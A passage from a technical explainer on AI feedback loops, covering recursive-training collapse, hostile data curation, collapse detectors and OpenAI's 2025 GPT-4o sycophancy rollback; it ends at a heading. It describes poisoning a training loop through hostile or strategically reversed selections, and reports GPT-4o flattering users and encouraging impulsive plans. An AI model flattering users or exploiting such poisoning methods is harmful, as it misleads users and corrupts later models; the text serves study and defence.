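Jamshidi also estimates a reproduction number, the average number of further false claims that one false claim produces. In the ring it was 0.86, so errors should die away unless new ones keep entering. New errors could therefore explain why the amplification factor was still 1.18. If each round added new errors equal to about a fifth of the first round's total, the error rate would rise by this much by the fifth round and eventually level off at about 1.4 times its starting value.

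The results for longer runs also look more like steady addition than compounding. In groups without a defence, the amplification factor was 1.19 after three rounds, 1.34 after five, 1.49 after seven and 1.68 after ten. The reproduction number reported for ten rounds is 1.32, and if errors had multiplied by that much each round, they would have grown about twelvefold.

### A simulated clinic

*Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), a preprint on primary care, seems to give a much stronger example of feedback. It simulates five administrative AI tools that pass information to one another, using 1,000 synthetic patients and 100 runs per scenario. A 1% disturbance over 100 feedback cycles produced a total error of 2.94 on the simulation's own scale. A single 10% disturbance without feedback produced 0.39, not far above the 0.31 from accidental drift alone.

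Besides feedback, the two scenarios differ in their disturbances. The first has a small disturbance that persists for 100 cycles, and the second has a larger one that occurs once. If the 1% disturbance enters afresh in every cycle, the first scenario receives ten times as much disturbance in total. Its error above the level of accidental drift was more than thirty times as large, so adding up the disturbances may not explain the whole gap, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from feedback. *The Ontological Attack Surface*, a later paper, concludes from these figures that the feedback channel matters and the size of the disturbance does not. To support that conclusion, the researchers would have to run each disturbance with and without feedback.

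*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026), an earlier preprint on the same simulated system, gives a cleaner comparison. The five tools handle scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals. The paper's amplification factor is 1 when the tools' errors simply add up. Without feedback, the factor was 1.009 (interval 0.925 to 1.099). When referrals also influenced later scheduling, it was 2.245 (interval 2.032 to 2.486).

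Neither preprint has been through peer review. The narrow intervals reflect only random variation between runs of the simulation, which takes settings such as a 28% triage error rate from published studies. They don't account for the possibility that referrals affect scheduling more weakly in a real clinic than in the simulation.

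## Noisy and hostile data in repeated retraining

Unlike a loop between agents, a loop through training data often has a selection stage, where people or software select some of a model's outputs and the next model learns from them. Some image services, for example, show each user several versions of a picture and train the next model on the versions that users choose. OpenAI similarly used people's ratings of replies as a training signal for GPT-4o. A tester can add noise at the selection stage by making some choices random or deliberately bad, then track the effect over several generations of models.

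### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues studied model collapse in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) by training each generation of models, including language models, on the previous generation's output. Rare content disappeared first, and the output eventually became generic or degenerate.

Chance alone can remove rare content. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and the next training set consists of 1,000 documents written by the current model. Even if the model reproduces the frequency exactly, there is a 37% chance that none of the new documents mentions the disease, in which case the next model never learns about it. For a topic in 1 document out of 100, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. According to Xie and Hu, if all the data are model-made, one output eventually replaces all the others, and each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its initial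 share. They also list two other sources of error, a network that can't represent the data and training that doesn't find the best fit.

In these loops, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a later result by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who studied keeping the old data and adding the new. In a linear model, the error grew steadily with replacement but stayed below a fixed limit with accumulation. The human share of the accumulated data still shrinks, to a tenth after nine additions of equal size, but none of the human data is lost.

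### Genuine and hostile selectors

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analyse a loop in which some of the selectors are hostile, such as people whom a competitor has paid to choose badly. Each selector sees several candidates and picks one with a probability proportional to its weight. Genuine users give output x the weight w(x), and hostile ones give it h(x). If φ is the share of hostile selectors and p(x) is the share of x among the model's outputs, then with many candidates and no human data,

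next p(x) = p(x) × [(1 − φ) × w(x)/W + φ × h(x)/H],

where W and H are the averages of w and h over the model's current outputs. An output becomes more common if the expression in square brackets is above 1. The rule assumes that the next model learns the selected data perfectly.

Wei and Zhang measure how well the model serves genuine users by W, the average weight they give its outputs. They derive upper and lower bounds on how W changes in one round. With many candidates, the update rule also gives the change exactly:

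change in W = (1 − φ) × Var(w)/W + φ × Cov(w, h)/H.

The variance, Var(w), measures how much the outputs differ in their appeal to genuine users. It can't be negative, so genuine selectors never lower W. The covariance, Cov(w, h), is positive if hostile selectors tend to favour the same outputs as genuine users and negative if they tend to favour the opposite ones. If it stays positive or zero, W keeps rising and the model converges on what genuine users like best. If it is negative, the two terms have opposite effects on W and convergence is no longer guaranteed. Because the covariance is calculated over the model's current outputs, its sign can change as the model changes.

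Careless selectors who choose at random give every output the same weight, so their weights have zero covariance with those of genuine users. They slow convergence but don't reverse it.

### A two-output example

A negative covariance removes the guarantee, but the model may still converge on what genuine users prefer. Suppose a model can produce only two outputs, A and B, and each starts at 50%. Genuine users weight them 2 to 1 in favour of A, and hostile selectors 1 to 2. The covariance is negative as long as both outputs exist. These figures are arithmetic from the update rule, not measurements:

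| Hostile selectors | A after 1 round | A after 10 | A after 20 | A settles at | B's growth factor when rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 99.5% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 56.7% | 86.2% | 94.2% | 100% | 0.95 |
| 40% | 53.3% | 70.1% | 76.1% | 80% | 1.10 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% | 1.25 |

With 20% hostile selectors, A still takes over, but more slowly. With 40%, it settles at 80%. The difference comes from the gain for a small amount of B (last column), which is the factor by which one round multiplies B's share when B is very rare. This gain is 0.5 + 1.5φ, so it reaches 1 when a third of the selectors are hostile. B dies out if fewer than a third are hostile, both persist between a third and two thirds, and A dies out above two thirds.

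Random selectors have a different effect. If 40% of selectors choose at random, A rises to 60% in the first round, just as it does with 20% hostile selectors. But B's growth factor when rare is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 40% = 0.7, and it would reach 1 only if everyone chose at random. Testers can't tell from one round with an even start whether many selectors are choosing at random or a smaller number are hostile.

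To find the threshold, a tester raises the share of hostile selectors in steps. Starting with B at 1% is quicker than starting with equal shares of A and B, where A is still rising after ten rounds with both 30% and 40% hostile selectors. With B at 1%, the tester needs only one round at each step. B's share is then 0.95% with 30% hostile selectors and 1.09% with 40%, and linear interpolation puts the threshold at about 34%, close to the true value. Reliably distinguishing 0.95% from 1.09% takes roughly 70,000 outputs at each step, but software can usually count them.

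The rule depends only on what selectors choose, not on their motives. Whether the 20% who prefer B are saboteurs or honest users with a minority taste, the model eventually stops producing what they want. Even with no hostile selectors, B falls to 0.1% in ten rounds, although genuine users give it half the weight of A. Converging on the majority's preference therefore also reduces variety.

### Tests with images

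Wei and Zhang tested the loop on image models, using small pictures in ten classes. They assumed that users rank the classes in a fixed order, with aeroplanes first. In each round, the image model generated 50,000 pictures, and a second model trained on simulated users' preferences selected 25,000 of them for training. Without interference, the image model produced more and more aeroplanes.

The researchers then reversed 20% of the recorded preferences. When they picked these at random, the model still produced a reasonable share of the two most popular classes, but the results varied a lot between runs. When they picked the 20% whose reversal would do the most harm, users' average satisfaction fell steadily and the model came to produce mostly the three least popular classes. Image quality didn't get noticeably worse, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

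In the two-output example, A still takes over when 20% of the selectors are hostile. The chosen reversals probably did more damage because they changed what the selection software had learned, and so affected far more than 20% of its choices. A test that adds only random noise could therefore make a loop look safer than it is.

Adding real pictures to the training data moved the model towards the mixture of classes in those pictures, but not towards what users preferred. The two-output example behaves the same way. Suppose half of each training set is real data, evenly divided between A and B. With 80% hostile selectors, A settles at about 41% instead of disappearing. With 20% hostile selectors, it settles at about 59% instead of taking over. Real data limit how far the model can move in either direction, but contain no information about which direction users want.

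### Restarting and continuing

Developers can train each new generation from the original base model or continue from the previous generation's parameters. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. The model wrote a continuation of each of 1,000 short passages of technical documentation. The next generation trained only on these continuations and then wrote its own continuations of the same passages, and the loop ran for 50 generations. No human text entered the training data, but human text prompted every continuation, which may have kept the model closer to its starting point than a fully closed loop would.

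The researchers gave each generation the same questions and converted its answers into lists of 384 numbers that represent their meaning. Their most sensitive indicator measures how widely the answers spread out:

indicator = log det(G + δI) − 384 × log n.

Here n is the number of answers, and G is a matrix that combines their lists of numbers. The determinant, det, multiplies the spreads in 384 independent directions, so the indicator falls when answers become more alike. A small constant, δ, keeps the logarithm finite if the answers stop varying in some direction. The table shows the change since the start:

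| Generation | Restart from base model | Continue from last generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 6 | −135 | −156 |
| 8 | −159 | −483 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 42 | −152 | −2,192 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

By the end, the typical spread across the 384 directions had fallen by about a third with restarts and by about 98% without them. Almost all of the decline in the restarted run came in the first five generations, after which the spread only fluctuated, although Gu and colleagues describe this run as contracting gradually. The run without restarts looked much the same until generation 6, and then its spread fell much further. A five-generation test would not have distinguished a loop that levels off from one that keeps losing variety.

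The researchers report only one run of each kind, and the continued run's results swing so widely that its final figure depends on when they stopped. By the end, the continued run had also received 50 times as much training as any restarted generation. A tester could check whether recycled text or extra training caused the difference by carrying the parameters forward in the same way while training on human text.

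In the continued run, the spread of answers fell early, while the repetition of phrases rose more gradually and jumped later. Phrases were as concentrated as if the model had used about 10,000 equally common phrases at the start and about 10 after 50 generations. With restarts, the number fell to about 75, so restarting didn't prevent repetition. The share of unique word pairs fell by more than half in both runs.

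A second, more cautious indicator from the same study gave no warning. This indicator, an upper limit that allows for answers the tester hasn't examined, stayed close to zero for 18 generations of the continued run, then rose sharply just as variety was collapsing. The researchers suggest that a few dominant kinds of answer had inflated it.

In the restarted run, the spread usually fell most for creative questions, although each category had few questions and the results were noisy. A tester who asked only factual questions might therefore underestimate the drop.

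### Screening data before training

Developers can also look for model-written text before they train on it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this without information about which model wrote the text. The tool measures the variety of words, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. It then calculates how far the text is from a sample of human writing on these measures, accounting for how much human texts vary and which measures are correlated.

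When the researchers left out scoring models related to the one that wrote the text, a machine-written document had an 82% to 96% chance of scoring higher than a human one, compared with 50% for guessing. Each figure comes from only 12 documents of each kind, tested twice. The false alarm rate depended on how the researchers set the cut-off, for which they targeted 5%. When they used the same 15 documents that had defined normal human writing, the tool wrongly flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical texts. With a separate set of 100 documents, the rate was 4% to 7% in each of the six types of text. Most of these "human" texts came from templates the researchers had written, so real legal or clinical writing might produce more false alarms.

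In a test of ranking collections by their share of artificial text, the score that combined three measures did slightly worse than the simplest measure, variety of words, alone. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true share, compared with 0.97 for variety of words. But the artificial text in that test consisted of repetitive templates, which are easy to recognise by their vocabulary, and Myakala and colleagues expect the other measures to matter more for fluent text. They didn't test any text from a model trained on model-made text, so the tool may detect artificial text but be unable to measure how far a collapse has progressed.

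Filtering helps by reducing the share of model-made data. Say half of a collection is model-made, and a filter removes 80% of that half and 5% of the human-made half. The model-made share then falls from 50% to about 17%. Without selection, the gain for an error in the model's output falls by the same amount.

However, the filter can itself cause the loss of variety it is supposed to prevent. SynthSentry flags text that differs from its sample of human writing, so it may wrongly remove unusual human writing. The researchers didn't test it on text by non-native speakers or on deliberately plain writing, both of which may have a small vocabulary. Over-filtering also removed useful content in a small trial, in which 70% of the collection was artificial. When a model was trained on the remaining text, its recall of eight invented facts stayed about the same until the filter had removed 75% of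 the collection, including some of the documents with the facts. The artificial text had not harmed recall, so the trial can't show whether filtering repairs any damage.

### When earlier labels decide what to keep

A filter can also become part of the loop. Zhang and Chen study this in statistical prediction, where researchers often have thousands of measurements per sample and keep only those that seem most relevant before fitting a model. If an earlier model supplied the labels, the procedure ranks each measurement by how well it predicts that model's output. Zhang and Chen call the resulting loss of relevant measurements screening collapse.

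In the simplest case, the measurements are independent and each model learns from r samples with p measurements each, where r is smaller than p. On average, each generation multiplies the original signal by r/p. With 500 samples and 1,000 measurements, the signal halves each time and is below 1% after seven generations. If the models add no noise of their own, the ranking ends up random. If the procedure then keeps 100 of the 1,000 measurements, the chance that three relevant ones all survive is about 0.1%. When measurements are related, the ranking can even reverse, with irrelevant measurements above relevant ones. A larger sample can't fix that, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong ranking more precise.

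Zhang and Chen also used a real dataset of 71 samples with 4,088 gene measurements each. As the labels passed through more generations, three screening methods chose genes that overlapped less and less with those chosen from the real labels. Predictions got worse even when the researchers fitted the final model to the real labels, because that model couldn't use genes the screening had discarded. Keeping half of the real labels generally helped, as did accumulating data from all generations, although one of the three methods remained less stable.

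None of this involved language models. But developers may use a model's judgements to train the quality filter that selects web pages for the next training set. If the filter learns to reject a kind of page that the earlier model undervalued, later models won't be trained on those pages, however well they learn from the rest. To test for this, developers could have people label a sample of pages in every generation and check how often the filter rejects pages that people labelled good.

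### From small loops to large-scale training

Critics of collapse experiments object that nobody trains a leading model only on its predecessor's unfiltered output. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites this criticism and tests a more realistic loop. At every stage, the latest model rewrites all the earlier data, and the researchers add a fixed amount of new human text. As the data set grows over six stages, the human share falls from 100% to about 15%. Collapse wasn't reliably visible in fewer than six stages, so realistic mixing at least delays it.

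As a remedy, the researchers also propose ignoring words during training that the model already predicts with a probability above some threshold, because models tend to be more confident about text they wrote themselves. They report that this allowed models to tolerate 2.3 times as much model-made data before collapse. In a simplified simulation with a bell-shaped distribution, ordinary training quickly reduced the spread of the data. A threshold of 0.85 delayed the loss considerably, but at 0.80 the spread could grow without limit. This happens because the correction multiplies the spread in each round, so a correction that is too strong makes the spread grow instead of shrink.

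Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues also cite work in which as little as 1% model-generated data caused collapse. Under the simple mixture rule from the first section, a 1% share gives a gain of 0.01, so an error would almost vanish in one generation. If both claims are right, "collapse" in that work must mean a lasting loss of quality from contaminated data, not an error that grows over generations.

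But the simple mixture rule leaves out selection, which can raise the gain well above the share of model-made data. For a rare output, the gain is

g = λ × k,

where λ is the share of model-made data and k is the factor by which selection multiplies the output's share. Suppose 0.1% of human text has some flattering style, selectors favour it 10 to 1, and 20% of the training data is model-made. By Wei and Zhang's rule for many candidates, k is 10 and the gain is 2. The style spreads until it makes up about 11% of the training data. The human data limit how far it spreads but don't prevent a hundredfold increase. If selectors see only two candidates at a time, k is about 1.8 and the gain 0.36, so the style levels off at 0.13%. The number of candidates can matter as much as the amount of human data.

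Small experiments are therefore a poor guide to how soon a large model would collapse, because that depends on how the training data is mixed and selected, and on whether developers restart from the base model. They are more useful for identifying what to measure. A developer could plant a harmless rare phrase in a small share of a model's outputs, run those outputs through its real selection and filtering process, and count how often the phrase appears in the resulting training set. This would measure selection and mixing at full scale without training a new model. It would not show what the next model does with the phrase, and forecasting collapse from a single generation is harder.

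## Early warning signals and false alarms

Developers can correct a feedback loop with little effort if they catch it early. A useful warning signal appears before the loop takes hold, is rare when no loop follows, and leaves time to act. Few signals meet all three conditions. Software that counts repeated sentences raises few false alarms, but the model is already repeating itself when the alarm goes off. Words such as "Wait" appear earlier, but they can also reflect mere uncertainty. One indicator in Gu and colleagues' retraining runs rose only as variety was collapsing.

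### Slow recovery near a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have a similar problem with tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a system moves into a different state. For example, a woodland may turn barren when rainfall drops too low. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* explains that systems near a tipping point recover more slowly from a disturbance, an effect called critical slowing down.

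The gain shows why. Suppose random noise disturbs a loop in every round:

dₙ₊₁ = g × dₙ + noise.

As g rises towards 1, each disturbance takes longer to fade. Successive values therefore become more alike, and new disturbances add to old ones that have not yet faded. The correlation between each value and the one before it, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals g. The variance equals the variance of the noise divided by 1 − g². *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) also uses a simple example to explain why both indicators rise.

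| Gain (and autocorrelation) | Rounds for a disturbance to halve | Variance, if the noise has variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 50.3 |

A tester can also measure recovery directly by planting a small false claim at turn 10, timing how long it takes to fade, and repeating this in other conversations at turns 50 and 100. If recovery takes longer at later turns, the gain is probably rising.

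The theory assumes that the gain approaches 1 gradually. A loop whose gain is 1.1 from the first round has no period of slow recovery. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes critical slowing down as a sign of a gradual loss of stability, which it distinguishes from tipping caused by noise or by the speed of a change. A single adversarial prompt could push a conversation into a different state without any such sign.

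Warning signals can also arise by chance. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that variance and autocorrelation often rise just before a system collapses by chance, because the period measured is largely taken up by the random excursion that led to the collapse. Researchers who study only systems that collapsed will therefore find false warnings. Testers who look for signals only in transcripts of delusional spirals would make the same mistake, so they need to run the same analysis on conversations that didn't spiral.

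Variance and autocorrelation can rise even if stability hasn't changed. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), changing, correlated noise is enough to raise both. For instance, if a user's mood starts to swing more widely, a chatbot's replies may vary more even though the gain is the same. A tester can also miss a real loss of stability by measuring the wrong thing. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable parts of a system can hide the signal until the system is very close to the tipping point. A tester who tracks only factual accuracy could therefore miss a loop in flattery. In a loop that overcorrects, the gain approaches −1, so the variance rises but the autocorrelation falls.

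Both indicators, variance and autocorrelation, need a lot of data. By the usual statistical standards, a tester needs roughly 430 rounds from each system to distinguish an autocorrelation of 0.8 from one of 0.9, but most test conversations have about 20. Longer measurements also leave less time to act. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of an ocean current, calculates that when a 50-year window is first long enough to detect the rise in variance, detecting the rise in autocorrelation takes about 75 years of data. Closer to the tipping point, the average time until a chance collapse is shorter than the window.

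Results from real systems are mixed. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) tested both indicators, autocorrelation and variance, on a model of cloud cover with a known tipping point. Autocorrelation never trended upward, and variance did for only one variable. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a similar failure for honey bee colony collapse.

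### The cumulative-sum detector

A cumulative-sum detector looks for a small, sustained rise in a signal. In each round, it adds the amount by which the signal exceeds a reference level, or subtracts the shortfall. The running total can't fall below zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold:

new total = max(0, old total + signal − reference level).

In this invented example, the signal is the number of flattering phrases in each reply, which normally averages 2. The reference level is 3 and the threshold is 5.

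| Round | Signal | Signal minus 3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

The signal is high by chance in round 2 and never goes higher in the later rounds, so a threshold on single values could not flag the later rounds without also flagging round 2. The detector can tell them apart because the later values stay high.

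Duan and colleagues used this method to predict statement loops, in which a reasoning model repeats whole sentences. They averaged the network's internal state over each sentence and used a simple classifier to turn the average into a score. The classifier distinguished sentences inside a loop from normal ones with 99.8% accuracy in the two models they examined in detail. Predicting a loop is harder because the alarm has to be based on sentences written before the repetition starts.

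The researchers set the threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest total they had seen in 50 normal answers. To ignore brief spikes, they required the total to stay above the threshold for three to five sentences in a row. They tuned both settings separately for each model, then tested eight open models on at least 50 looping and 50 normal answers each, all to LoopBench problems. These are the results for four of them:

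| Model | Loops caught early | False alarms | Average lead, sentences | Average lead, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 44 | 1,664 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 45 | 1,815 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 32% | 51 | 1,751 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74% | 28% | 41 | 1,421 |

Across all eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of loops before they began and raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers. Without the rule about consecutive sentences, it caught 72% to 86% but raised false alarms on 40% to 62%. The lead times are averages over the loops it caught.

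The false alarm rates are surprisingly high for such a strict threshold. If the test answers resembled the 50 calibration answers, a new normal answer would exceed the highest calibration total only about once in 51 times, or 2%. One possible reason is that the test answers were longer. The researchers set the reference level at the average score of normal answers, so nothing pulls the total down on average, and it tends to climb higher in longer answers. A higher reference level, as in the invented example, would reduce this problem.

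The lead time is long enough for software to intervene, but the benefit of doing so early is uncertain. When the software responded to the early alarm by instructing the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to conclude, the model finished its reasoning in 88% of loops, compared with 80% when the software waited for three repeats. The difference is four answers out of 50, which could be chance. The researchers tried the instruction only on answers that looped, so they didn't measure how often it would spoil a good answer after a false alarm.

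### Comparing detectors at equal false-alarm rates

For that DeepSeek model, adding the rule about consecutive sentences reduced the detector's false alarms from 44% to 24%, but also reduced the share of loops it caught from 82% to 74%. These figures don't show which version is better, because any detector can catch more loops if its threshold is lower. To compare them fairly, a tester has to set the thresholds so that both versions raise false alarms equally often, then see which catches more loops.

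Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, tested several kinds of detector and decided in advance to accept only settings with a false-alarm rate between 3% and 7%, or about one false alarm in 20 normal cases. His main data came from financial markets and a film recommender, not language models. The market data had 16 segments from the crashes of February 2018 and March 2020 and 38 comparison segments. For the recommender, software replayed the film ratings of 40,339 people, and a collapse meant that the recommender failed to find films they were known to like.

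Mullett tested his own detector and six standard methods, including variance, autocorrelation and the cumulative sum. None had an acceptable setting on either data set. At its planned setting, his detector never raised an alarm, so it missed every collapse.

Before a collapse, the recommender tended to amplify disturbances more, depend more on its own recent output and offer less variety, but the differences were tiny. The largest, in variety, implies that a case heading for collapse had only about a 55% chance of showing less variety than a normal one. All three differences appeared together only at the 50-step length that Mullett had chosen in advance. At 40 steps the difference in amplification reversed, and at 60 the other two were indistinguishable from zero. In the markets, the pattern appeared only in averages over the last 30 minutes of each segment.

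The failure of all the detectors is less conclusive than it seems. With 38 comparison segments, a detector had to raise exactly two false alarms to fall within the accepted false alarm rate of 3% to 7%. The recommender data had thousands of normal cases, but Mullett tried only preset settings, which could skip the accepted range. In the 40-step version, two neighbouring settings of the variance method differed by 3,559 false alarms out of 6,562 normal cases. More closely spaced settings might have included an acceptable one.

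When Mullett loosened his own detector on the market data, it caught 3 of the 16 crash segments and raised false alarms on 9 of the 38 comparison segments, the same counts as the autocorrelation method. Both methods therefore raised alarms slightly less often in crashes than in normal periods.

Mullett's only check on language models is a secondary one, using values read off published graphs of Shumailov and colleagues' model collapse experiments. All three measures moved in the expected direction, but he didn't measure false alarms. The measures also changed during the collapse, within the first generations of retraining, so the check can't show that they would have given a warning beforehand. Mullett founded a company that has applied for a patent on related monitoring methods, which gives him a financial interest in the pattern, though he reports his own detector's failure plainly.

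### Forecasting collapse from single generations

Developers could try to calculate the risk of collapse before they start retraining, instead of waiting for a signal. Zhang, Du and Luhan did this for small models that generate points or pictures in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026). Each generation trained on 128 examples, some real and the rest from the previous model. The researchers counted a run as a failure if, after six rounds, the model produced typical examples of a rare type less than half as often as they occurred in the real data.

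The forecast combines two parts. The first is the number of rare examples that end up in each training set. This is a matter of chance, but its probabilities follow exactly from the mixture of real and model-made data and the previous model's output. The second is how a model responds to that number, which the researchers measured by training many models for one generation each. They then multiplied the parts together:

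risk = μ × P₀ × P₁ × … × P₅ × h.

Here μ lists the probability of each possible count of rare examples in the first training set. Each P is a table of the probabilities of moving from one count to another in one round, and h lists, for each count, the probability that a model trained on a set with that many rare examples fails.

The researchers fixed their forecasts before running the full retraining chains to test them, so they couldn't adjust the method to fit the results. They tested ten kinds of model on two-dimensional data. For nine, the forecast risk was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a standard version of an image-generation method called DDIM, it was off by 16.4. This model produced more outliers with each round, a drift that was not fully visible in models trained for a single generation.

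One proposed early warning of drift is a change in the share of typical examples among the rare ones between rounds 3 and 5. The cut-offs for this check were set on five models, and the check was then tested on five others. It classed four of these as stable, but only two of the four met every standard for forecast accuracy. The other two missed narrowly, and all five test models had average errors below 6 points.

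On pictures of T-shirts with a minority of bags, the forecast's average error was 3.1 points, compared with 10.8 for a simple forecast that assumed each model copies the proportions in its training data. In one setting where the researchers added noise to the model-made pictures, the forecast risk of failure was 34.6%, close to the observed 35.4%. When they used responses measured without noise, the forecast was 8.8%. Developers would therefore have to measure responses under the same disturbance they expect in use.

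In the same runs, a developer who tracked only the share of bags would have received no warning that the bags were getting worse. After six noisy rounds, bags still made up more than a fifth of the pictures, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had turned some T-shirts into poor bags while spoiling the good bags.

The method depends less on single generations than its name suggests. To obtain realistic training sets, Zhang and colleagues first ran short pilot chains, and in the two-dimensional tests they saved output from as late as round 5 to forecast round 6. The method saves work mainly by running these chains at a few settings and calculating the risk for thousands of others. Zhang and colleagues did not test language models, for which it would be harder to choose what to count and to afford training many copies.

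### When loops are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if loops are rare. If 20 of 10,000 conversations develop a loop, a detector that catches 95% of loops and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations would raise 19 correct alarms and 499 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Loop develops (20) | 19 | 1 |
| No loop (9,980) | 499 | 9,481 |

Only 19 of the 518 alarms, or 3.7%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.19%. A test with 50 normal answers can't verify a rate that low, since a single false alarm would give a rate of 2%.

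Researchers often use balanced test sets, which overstate the share of alarms that would be real when loops are rare. In Duan and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B, about 68% of alarms are real when half of the answers loop. But this model produced statement loops on only about a tenth of LoopBench problems. At that rate, 1,000 answers would produce 64 correct alarms and 270 false ones, so only 19% of the alarms would be real. Ordinary questions cause fewer loops than LoopBench problems, so the share would be even lower.

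The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per reply or per conversation. If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it checks a reply, and the checks are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 64% of normal 20-turn conversations.

Applying a second detector to the flagged conversations helps if the two detectors make different mistakes. If the second were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would keep 18 of the 19 real cases and only 25 of the 499 false ones. But two detectors that read the same transcript will often make the same mistakes. A better second check is to rerun the flagged conversations with neutral text in place of the model's earlier replies. The tester needs to do this for only 518 conversations instead of 10,000.

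The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. A developer can tolerate hundreds if each one only starts another automatic check, but even a few could do harm if they end conversations with distressed users.

### No loops in 300 trials

A test may find no loops even if the model sometimes produces them. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 trials, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so finding no loops is compatible with a rate of up to about 1% at the 95% confidence level. In general, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

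If 20 in 10,000 conversations develop a loop, 300 trials have a 55% chance of finding none. A tester would need about 1,500 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the detector catches only 64% of loops, the 95% upper confidence limit on the loop rate after 300 trials without an alarm rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The trials must be independent. Three hundred replies from 15 conversations of 20 turns are closer to 15 trials than to 300, because replies in the same conversation influence one another. Fifteen clean conversations are compatible with a rate of up to 18%.

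The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test, including the model version, the surrounding software, the users and the number of rounds. In Gu and colleagues' retraining experiment, for example, even a thousand clean trials of five generations each could have missed the collapse, which came later.

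## Stress tests in release decisions and in law

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in most tests, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' ratings of ChatGPT's replies, so the case involved one of the slower return paths, through training, as well as ordinary sycophancy.

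### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. Developers test many small changes separately, then combine them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving memory and more recent data.

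The combined model did well on fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their ratings and usage with other users'. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the experts' impressions against the good results and chose to release the model.

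The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

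OpenAI is more certain about what happened than about why:

| Claim | How certain OpenAI is |
|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic | States it as fact |
| The update added a reward signal from users' ratings | States it as fact |
| No release test tracked sycophancy | States it as fact |
| Several changes caused the problem in combination | "Early assessment" that each may have contributed |
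| The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had restrained sycophancy | Believes it |
| Users' ratings amplified the shift | Calls it likely |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Has seen it in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI could have established the cause by retraining the model without the new reward signal, but it describes no such experiment. Its explanation is still plausible. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they carry 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight on ratings would therefore reverse the ranking, even though each would look harmless when tested separately.

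The incident doesn't show that the loop had a gain above 1. To show that, OpenAI would have had to train another update on ratings of the flattering version and find that the new update flattered users even more, but the company rolled back the flattering version first.

### Tests that could have caught it

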